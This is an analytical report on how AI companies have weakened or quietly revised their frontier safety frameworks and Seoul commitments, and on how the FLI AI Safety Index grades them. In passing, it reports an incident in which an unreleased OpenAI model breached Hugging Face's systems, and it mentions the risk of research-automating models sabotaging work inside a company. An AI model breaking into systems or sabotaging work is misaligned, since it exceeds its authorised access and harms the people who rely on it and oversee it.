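In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. These four are among the six companies whose frameworks covered both kinds of halt in METR's comparison. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, are not in the institute's index.

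The case against Anthropic is the strongest because the company's own documents confirm it. One reviewer described the new commitment as mere "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. This is slightly unfair, since Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations, but they are so narrow that they hardly affect the reviewer's conclusion.

OpenAI has weakened its pledge without removing it. Version 2 still rules out deploying a High-capability model before OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks. A reviewer pointed out that the same document "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The safeguards that count as sufficient could therefore change if another company released a dangerous model without them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes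 recommendations and that OpenAI's leadership takes the final decisions. Those leaders would decide whether to adjust the requirements while also having to worry about losing customers.

The finding is harder to confirm for the other two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but METR still listed conditions for both kinds of halt in version 3.0. Since METR records only whether such conditions are present, the two may disagree about how strong the conditions are. Meta's promise to "stop development" was the most plainly worded of the five in METR's comparison. If Meta has backslid, either it did so in a later version or the reviewers gave more weight to other clauses. The institute's main findings do not quote the clause the reviewers had in mind.

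The institute's summary also makes one criticism sound broader than it was. It cites "reviewers" as saying that the changes at all four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed findings attribute this opinion to one reviewer, who was discussing Anthropic. Axios then attributed it to the panel. The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade of the nine companies, so a detailed framework with a weak duty to halt apparently still compared well with the others.

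### The companies' case and the critics' answer

One defence of loose wording is that the science is young. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades of research, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, much as they release an early version of a product. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

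Anthropic does well by the first of these standards. It published five versions between February and July 2026, and it keeps a public log of changes. It has also seen thresholds fail. On 10 February 2026 it reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the old thresholds for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

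Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later, just as the rule was about to apply. The old thresholds may not have worked, in which case Anthropic was right to rethink them, or it may have wanted to avoid being bound by them. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework when a model seemed to be reaching a threshold. The timing fits both explanations, so the new wording is better evidence. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to redraw a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the duty to halt should depend on what competitors are doing.

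Anthropic argues separately that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the others did not, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a halt commitment of sorts, but only a change in Anthropic's own judgment would trigger it.

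The argument is serious, because a pause at one company does little good if an equally dangerous model comes out elsewhere a month later. But every company can say this about its competitors. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw the same loophole at "all the developers", because none has to apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't. The institute also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All of them want several companies and countries to stop together under verifiable terms, and none has offered to stop first.

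Other critics are more concerned about trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks it will still influence the company somewhat, especially through its regular risk reports and the requirement that several people approve big advances. But he also says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

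Some testimony supports this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not give in to temptation. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold the company to it. The reply is one person's recollection, though it fits the opening sentence of the old policy.

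The complaint was still being made in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, included the loss of unilateral commitments in a list of the company's failings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied at length with his own list of decisions that had been costly to Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos. Such a record is a reason to trust the company's judgement, but even people who don't trust that judgement are supposed to be able to rely on a halt commitment.

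In 2026, OpenAI also showed that a company can pause alone, at least briefly. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the work on safeguards became more urgent because of the evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the threshold seems to have had some effect even without a specified response.

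In November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said that no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay weakens but doesn't refute the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, because paragraph IV could require a company to wait until its safeguards are adequate, which might take years.

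### Whether a conditional pledge meets the Seoul text

The promise to halt in paragraph IV has no exception for competitors. The best defence of a conditional pledge is probably that companies set their own thresholds, and the Seoul text lets them use risk estimates or deployment context to do so. A company could define its threshold by the risk its model *adds* when similar models already exist. If competitors had released equally dangerous models, the added risk would be small, and the company could proceed without breaking paragraph IV.

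This is ingenious, but it fits badly with paragraph II, under which thresholds mark the point where a severe risk becomes intolerable. A risk does not become more tolerable because two companies impose it instead of one. It is also not quite what Anthropic has done. In its risk reports, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the total. It also sets out a procedure for going ahead when the risk from the industry's models is high and its own contribution is relatively small. This is admirably open, but paragraph IV could require the company to stop in that situation.

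On the plainest reading, Anthropic still meets the Seoul requirements to define thresholds and explain changes, but no longer meets the final sentence of paragraph IV. Anthropic could appeal to the clause that lets approaches evolve, since it has explained its changes in detail, or argue that its signature at Seoul still binds it, whatever its own policy contains. But the signatories promised to set out in advance what they would do when a model crossed a threshold, and a company can't easily claim to be bound by a unilateral promise while stating in its policy that it cannot make one.

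Under the same reading, results for the other four are mixed. Meta's December 2025 wording met paragraph IV, although Meta alone would judge whether it could mitigate the risk. OpenAI's version 2 meets it unless the company uses its freedom to adjust the requirements. xAI's framework, as METR recorded it, fell short because it had no conditions for halting development. Whether Google DeepMind meets it depends on whether METR or the institute's reviewers are right about how much of its commitment remains.

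Anthropic's position may change again soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a new policy on the pace of development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough alone.

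## Comparing versions to find unannounced changes

Anthropic publicly dropped its unilateral pause pledge, releasing a new version of its policy with a long explanation. Smaller changes are easier to miss. If a company deletes one sentence from a twenty-page policy and publishes the rest under the same title, people who read only the new version will not know that anything was removed.

In one clause of the Seoul text, companies promised to explain any changes to their policies publicly. To check this, a tracker needs a copy of the old version to compare with the new one. The tracker can then list what changed and look for the company's explanation. An unexplained change breaks the promise even if it improves the policy, and a company can keep the promise while making its policy much weaker, as long as it explains the change publicly.

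### How to compare two versions

The work has five steps:

1. Save a dated copy of each version, because the company may later replace it or take it down.
2. Compare the two texts, usually with software that marks every deletion and addition. Lawyers call the marked-up copy a redline.
3. Discard changes in formatting, and check whether a missing promise has only moved to another page.
4. Look for the remaining changes in the company's change log and announcements, and note any reasons it gives.
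5. Judge whether the company now promises less. One way is to imagine a particular model and ask whether the new text allows something that the old text prohibited.

Software is better at finding differences than at judging which ones matter. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service that monitors companies' policies, compared copies of a web page about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework from 4 and 6 July 2026. It flagged two of the page's eight sentences. One had lost a title line, and the other had gained the word "Loading…", perhaps because the service copied the page before it had finished loading. ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as low in severity and described it as formatting. But it still began its summary by reporting that OpenAI "updated" the framework, and anyone who only counted such records would count this as a policy change.

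The same record shows how a service like this could miss a real change. The page it compared only introduces the framework and links to it, so OpenAI could have rewritten a clause in the framework itself without changing any of those eight sentences.

A redline is nearly useless after a complete rewrite because almost every line is new. Someone has to match the old promises to the new ones by subject, which takes hours and some knowledge of the field. This is probably why individual researchers, not software, have raised many of the known cases.

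### Who keeps the copies

METR has an archive of nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to July 2026. Anthropic also keeps its old versions online and offers redlines for several, though not for version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite. An outside archive is still useful because a company controls its own website. Archives also need to keep documents' labels. An early copy of METR's list marks xAI's framework as a draft, and without that label a reader could mistake it for a final policy.

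The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a monitor separate from its Seoul Commitment Tracker. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Watchtower records both changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It therefore covers more than a monitor that only compares versions, since a company can violate a policy without changing its text. Its analyses cover OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and it was still adding cases in 2026.

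Independent researchers do much of the work of comparing versions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which compares the company's first two policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". That promise is stricter than the Seoul clause, which doesn't say how complete an update must be. But Anthropic's log for the second policy, version 2.0, covers only what the company calls the "most notable changes".

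### The test missing from OpenAI's change log

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025. The change at issue concerns fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous, for example by teaching it about toxins or training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to run evaluations on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse", in order to test the worst case the company knew of. Version 2 does not include this general promise. OpenAI now promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available settings and supporting software, and to tailor the tests to the access attackers are likely to have. It mentions fine-tuning as an example of what it might do if it planned to release the model's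 weights.

OpenAI lists twelve key changes in an appendix to version 2 but doesn't mention the dropped promise. The closest item is the sixth, in which OpenAI says it provides "more detail" on how it draws out a model's full abilities. A reader of the list would think this part of the framework had only become clearer.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change and wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and pointed out that the company did not strictly have to. However, the Seoul clause required OpenAI to explain the changes it made.

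Under the old text, OpenAI had to test a version of a model fine-tuned for weapons work even if it offered the model only through its own service. Under the new text, it can argue that users of such a model will never have the weights and skip this test, so the promise is weaker. The change has a reasonable justification, because testing against impossible attacks wastes time. OpenAI also says that allowing customers to fine-tune an existing model can require a new assessment. But a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them too, and the log doesn't record that the rule used to be stricter.

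Comparing the threshold tables turns up two more changes that the log does not list specifically:

- The first framework put a model at the Critical level if it could help *anyone* create a known biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological threat. In version 2, Critical covers highly dangerous new threats and the full automation of biological weapons work, so a model that only helped people make known weapons would no longer reach it. This matters because Critical is the level at which OpenAI restricts development as well as release.
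- The Critical level for cyberattacks used to require a model that could break into software "across all software projects". Now it is enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model would reach this level sooner, so the rule is stricter.

The log does contain a new general definition of Critical as a threat of a new kind, which implies the change on weapons without stating it. One of the unlisted changes makes the framework stricter, so the omissions may come from a brief summary rather than an attempt to hide bad news. That explanation doesn't satisfy the Seoul clause, but it is a reason to be careful about saying the changes were made "quietly".

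OpenAI did disclose some other losses, writing that it would give less priority to safety drills and stop treating persuasion as one of the framework's risks. It explained that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for severe harm and needed solutions across society. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects this explanation, because the old High level for persuasion described a model with the influence of someone who can change a whole country. For the fine-tuning change, however, the log gave no reason at all.

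### Anthropic's footnote of May 2025

Anthropic divides its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard is supposed to protect a model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and the company's own employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the protection against employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied ASL-3 to.

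The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders and everyone compromised by a state. Its new footnote defines insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

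Anthropic disclosed this change on its website, calling it "a minor revision", and gave two reasons for it in the log at the back of the policy. The first is that the weapons risk ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. The second is that a model that automates AI research is dangerous mainly because it might sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without anyone stealing the weights.

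These reasons are serious but not conclusive. A stolen model could also reach many people if the thief sold or published it. The standard still covers criminal groups, which often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic doesn't have to defend against what that employee could do, outsiders who take over the account may be able to do the same. Anthropic wrote that relatively few employees could steal a model, but it didn't state in the policy how many have the kind of access the footnote describes. Without that number, people outside the company can't tell whether the revision was minor.

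Readers also can't tell from the texts why Anthropic made the change that week, so close to the release that outsiders had little time to object. Anthropic explained why it thought the protection unnecessary, but not the timing. It may have concluded that the old rule protected against the wrong thing, or found that it could not meet the rule in time. The policy shows which standard applied on 13 May, but not whether Anthropic's security met it.

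Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company's policy contained no public definition of ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that in October 2024 the company had changed how its safety levels worked.

The change log in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, records a decision to drop the commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. Anthropic explained that thresholds don't fall neatly into levels, so the rule would add needless complexity. But its web summary of the same version mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Readers had to open the policy itself to learn that the earlier commitment was gone.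 Anthropic kept the Seoul promise here, but few people would notice the disclosure.

### xAI's move from draft to final text

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. By Gallagher's account, the draft "largely consisted of placeholders", while the August version contained a clear limit: xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

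On this evidence, the final version was stronger than the draft in at least one respect. Gallagher does not report that xAI dropped any capability thresholds from the draft, and a claim that it did would need support from the two texts. The new limit does not settle that question, and it would not make up for a dropped weapons threshold, because MASK measures a model's tendency to lie rather than its ability to help someone build a weapon.

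xAI could also answer that deleting something from a draft breaks no promise. However, for six months the draft was all it had published to meet the Seoul pledge, and a company can't very well count a document as a commitment when the deadline arrives and as a mere proposal when it wants to change it. The safest course would have been to publish a list of changes with the August version. Gallagher's account includes no explanation from xAI of what changed between the two.

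### Changes in 2026

Anthropic revised its policy often in 2026 and logged each revision. The first four show how much the descriptions in a log can vary.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's description | Effect on the promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | New structure, with public safety goals and risk reports | "A comprehensive rewrite", explained in a separate post | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting |
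| 3.1, April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | No significant change to the substance | Weaker than one reading of the old text |
| 3.2, April | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | A new authority and formal briefings | Stronger |
| 3.3, May | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | An attempt to "better track the threat model of concern" | Unclear from the web summary |

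Version 3.1 is the most interesting case for this method because Anthropic called the edit a clarification. The old text referred to AI that compressed two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and said it meant the overall rate. Researchers can become twice as productive without AI advancing twice as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic therefore probably ruled out the stricter reading, which weakened the promise only for readers who had relied on it.

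A company may delete a goal after meeting it. In April 2026, Anthropic removed the goal of launching several ambitious research projects from its safety roadmap. It had already launched the projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for them. A program that counted deleted goals would have wrongly flagged this as a retreat.

Version 3.0 had to be compared with the old policy by subject, which Williams and Freund did. They traced some of the new recommendations for the industry back to Anthropic's old unilateral commitments, and identified promises that still apply whatever competitors do, such as keeping at least ASL-3 protections on models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said in its post on the rewrite that the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, but that other parts of its original plan had not worked out. This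 explanation is about as full as anyone could expect under the Seoul clause, even though it accompanied one of the largest losses.

A company can also publish a second policy without changing the first. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The legally binding document therefore promised less than the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Comparing versions of the older policy would not have revealed this, because its text had not changed.

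OpenAI also has two documents now. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, has its own section on how OpenAI updates and approves the text. Trackers will have to monitor both and check whether a promise in one is missing from the other.

A company can also change how it interprets a promise. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it defended its choice of safeguards by saying its framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Gallagher. Critics thought the wording was clear. If they were right, OpenAI had in effect loosened a requirement without editing it, and a tracker could find this only by reading the documents published with the model.

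### When a weaker promise is an adaptation

Companies often describe a revision as learning from experience, while critics describe the same revision as backsliding. They disagree partly because they conflate whether the new text binds the company less with whether the public is less safe. Comparing the wording of the two versions can usually answer the first question, but the second depends on how well the old rule worked. A revision is a reasonable adaptation if the company has learned that a rule does not serve its purpose and replaces it with one that serves that purpose at least as well.

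Anthropic's version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the required interval between full sets of evaluations from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had made its staff rush tests they could have improved. Under the old rule, it also disclosed that it had finished the latest set three days late. The new rule is looser, but it might still be safer if the tests became much better. That gain would shrink if models began to improve faster, because a dangerous ability could then appear between two rounds.

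The same revision removed a sixfold safety margin between current models and the danger thresholds. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish such a margin, and said the science was not mature enough to set a precise one. This was honest, and dropping a number that nobody can measure is sensible, but uncertainty about where a danger begins could equally justify a larger margin. The case for adaptation is weaker here than for the testing interval, because Anthropic did not replace the margin with anything that clearly serves the same purpose.

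EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that SaferAI's score for Anthropic fell from 2.2 to 1.9, mainly because the company had moved away from precisely defined thresholds. This is a second-hand report without a breakdown by criterion, so it supports little more than the direction of the change. A lower score makes sense, because Anthropic had presented version 2.0 of its policy as "more flexible and nuanced", and SaferAI's rubric rewards rules that outsiders can check. SaferAI's later scores are percentages, so the fall can't easily be compared with the effect of later revisions.

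A lower score does not show why a company made a change. The best evidence about motive comes from people who were there. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. If he is right, a strict rule can distort the tests meant to enforce it. That is an argument for changing the rule, but also for letting someone outside the company run the tests, which would remove some of the pressure without weakening the promise.

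A company may do more or less than its written policy promises. OpenAI may have continued to test fine-tuned models after it stopped promising to, and Anthropic may protect its weights against more employees than its standard requires. A company may also leave a strict promise in its policy for years and ignore it. Checking this requires looking at what the company did when it released a model.

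## Expert panels and company surveys

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies and asked, among other things, whether they had tested a version of their latest model fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. OpenAI answered "None for gpt-5.5", explaining that it does not release this model's weights. OpenAI had dropped its general promise to run such tests in 2025, and by its own account it has since skipped them for at least one major model.

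The institute uses the answers in its AI Safety Index. Because the index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, its overall grades are a poor guide to whether a company kept them. The grades for safety frameworks are more useful.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index began in November 2024 with six companies, and two more editions followed in July and December 2025. The December edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, added Mistral AI and two indicators. The institute's home page listed no newer edition on 2 December 2026.

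### How the index produces a grade

An indicator is a topic on which the institute collects facts about each company. The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Information Sharing and Public Messaging (ten indicators), on how openly a company describes its models and what it tells governments and the public;
- Current Harms (nine), on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use;
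- Risk Assessment (six), on tests for dangerous capabilities, including those by outsiders;
- Safety Frameworks (four), on the published policies, using SaferAI's categories;
- Existential Safety (four), on plans and research for controlling much more capable AI;
- Governance and Accountability (four), on company structure and protection for whistleblowers.

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rank on the Arena leaderboard and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

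Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to the reviewers the same day. The grades therefore don't reflect the Hugging Face breach in July or the pauses in training that followed. The evidence on OpenAI mostly concerns GPT-5.5, not Astra.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, was the only new member. Some reviewers hold strong public views about the companies. David Krueger, for example, called their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. Another equally qualified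 panel might have been more lenient, though the reviewers' views don't make the grades wrong.

Each reviewer graded only domains in their area of expertise and gave each company one letter per domain. They did not grade individual indicators and could weight each one as they saw fit. The institute briefly described what an A, B, C, D or F should mean, based on absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail.

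The institute then converted the letter grades to numbers on the US GPA scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. A plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. For example, if three reviewers gave a framework a B, a C+ and a C, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or about 2.43.

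The reviewers' freedom to choose weights can make a large difference to the grades. For one of the four governance indicators, the institute's staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, using public documents and survey answers. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google DeepMind 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. But the reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. They evidently gave more weight to other evidence, and the institute reports that they found OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of whistleblowers inconsistent with the companies' policies. It is sensible to consider this, since a good policy does little good if a company punishes people for using it. However, nobody outside the panel can work out how much weight each piece of evidence received.

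### What the index records about the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing and Public Messaging. The Future of Life Institute defines the indicator as adherence to the pledges to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. In practice, it records whether a company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has implemented that framework. The survey included direct questions about the last two points, so readers can compare the entries with the companies' own answers.

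| Company | Signed | Institute's entry | Company's survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | Same |
| Meta | Yes | Published, substantially implemented | Same |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | Published, fully implemented |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | No response |
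| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | Not published |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not published | No response |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | – | No response |
| DeepSeek | No | – | No response |

For four of the five companies that answered, the entry matches what the company said about itself. The exception is Google DeepMind, which claimed to have implemented everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". The institute recorded implementation as still in progress and doesn't explain the difference. Its staff may have doubted the claim or kept an entry from an earlier edition.

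The entries on publication are easy to check and agree with METR's index. Those on implementation are much weaker evidence, because each company judged its own progress. The survey defines "substantially implemented" as having most of the framework's policies and safeguards operational. It also asked companies that chose this answer to name what was still missing, but neither Anthropic's nor Meta's published answer does so. OpenAI chose the more modest description even though it published its first framework more than a year before Meta did. This doesn't show that Meta is further ahead, because OpenAI may have more to implement or be stricter about what counts.

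The indicator also leaves out most of the pledge, including whether a company set measurable thresholds, promised to halt or explained its changes. The institute covers some of this under Safety Frameworks, which it notes is directly related to the indicator.

The indicator can have very little effect on the overall grade. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, the Seoul commitments would make up a tenth of the domain's one-sixth share of the total, or about 1.7%. Raising a company from an F to an A on this indicator alone would then add about 0.07 to its overall score. Each reviewer chose their own weights, so the real effect may be higher or lower. The ten indicators also include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. With equal weights,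 each of these would count as much as keeping the Seoul pledge.

The letter-grade descriptions for this domain cover disclosure, cooperation with outside evaluators and support for regulation, but they don't mention keeping voluntary commitments. A reviewer could follow them carefully without considering whether a company had broken the promise it made at the Seoul summit.

The results for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud suggest that breaking the commitments had little effect on a company's grades. Z.ai signed them but published no framework, while Alibaba Cloud never signed. Both got a D for information sharing and a D- for safety frameworks. The institute also advised both to publish a full framework, although Z.ai had already promised to do so by February 2025. It warns reviewers that voluntary commitments are less common in China, partly because companies there respond more to regulation and draft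 standards. This is a reasonable excuse for not signing, but hardly for failing to publish a framework after promising one.

### The grades

The table gives the overall and framework grades from the last two editions. The overall scores for December 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's web page for that edition.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 |
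|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral AI | – | F (0.33) | – | F |

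No company has scored above a C+ overall in either edition. The companies fall into clear groups, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and Meta well ahead of the rest. The order within the last group means less, since only 0.01 separates Z.ai in fifth place from Alibaba Cloud in sixth.

The overall grades can be misleading about the Seoul commitments. xAI failed overall despite publishing a framework, while Z.ai passed with a D- without publishing one. On frameworks alone, xAI ranks fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Other factors lowered its overall grade, including an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

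The framework grades correspond fairly well to what the companies published. The four companies that got a D- or an F have no framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did slightly better than the other two because they have dedicated safety teams. Among the companies with frameworks, reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed and credited it with defined risk tiers, an officer in charge of the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. They thought Meta's was strong on how threats might unfold but inadequate on chemical and biological weapons. The panel advised all four leading companies to make their thresholds measurable or quantitative, so even Anthropic, with its B-, may fall seriously short of paragraph II.

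Since December, Anthropic's framework grade has risen from a C+ to a B- and Meta's from a D+ to a C-, even though reviewers thought both had retreated on pauses. Reviewers may have decided that Anthropic's new reports and outside reviews, and Meta's fuller framework, outweighed what the companies had removed. Trager's arrival may also have shifted the averages. The published results don't show whether either explanation is right.

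### Why OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C

OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in July. This lowered its letter grade because the cutoff for a C+ is 2.3.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain exactly how it turns an average back into a letter, but the scorecards for both editions fit a rule of rounding down. A company with an average from 2.3 to just under 2.7 gets a C+, and a B- starts at 2.7. The institute seems to have applied the rule inconsistently, since its July scorecard gives OpenAI a C, the grade Axios reported, while the results chapter of the same report gives it a C+.

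If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, six of the nine overall grades would be higher. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would keep its C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each have a D. xAI and DeepSeek would just pass with a D-, leaving Mistral AI as the only failure. The institute presented the three failing grades, which went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. Two of those failing grades depend on the rounding rule, though the conclusion may well be true.

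The scorecard's arrows are misleading for the same reason. They mark changes in letter grades, so OpenAI got a downward arrow when its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud got none when theirs fell by 0.07 and 0.11.

A fall of 0.03 in OpenAI's overall score could easily come from one reviewer. The overall score is an average of six domains, so a drop of 0.18 in a single domain lowers it by 0.03. If five reviewers graded that domain and one of them marked OpenAI down by a full letter, the domain score would fall by 0.2, which is enough to account for the whole change.

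The domain grades do show some movement underneath.

| Domain | OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | C- | C |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | C+ | C |
| Information Sharing | B | B- |

OpenAI's grade fell in three domains and rose in two. The largest fall was in risk assessment, and it may be real. Reviewers complained that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Reviewers also doubted that the outside testers OpenAI had paid were independent. But the panel may have become stricter with everyone, since Anthropic fell from a B to a C+ in the same domain and OpenAI moved into first place despite its lower grade. The two new indicators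 probably did not cause OpenAI's overall fall, because both belong to Current Harms, where its grade rose.

OpenAI's overall score in July was practically the same as in December, and its new letter grade makes the change look bigger than it was. The changes were larger for xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost more than half a point, and for Meta, which gained 0.22. One reviewer's change of mind could hardly produce shifts of that size, although xAI's drop coincided with its failure to answer the survey.

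### Who answered the survey

The institute sent out the survey on 20 April 2026. It has 34 questions according to its instructions and section headings, though the methods chapter gives 35. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about safety tests by outsiders before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Only one is specifically about the Seoul commitments.

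Most of the questions are multiple choice, with room for comments. For example, the institute asks what kind of access outside testers had to a model, how long they had it, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's approval. Companies can skip any question. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped most of the whistleblowing section by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. The institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey can't reveal much that a company wants to keep secret.

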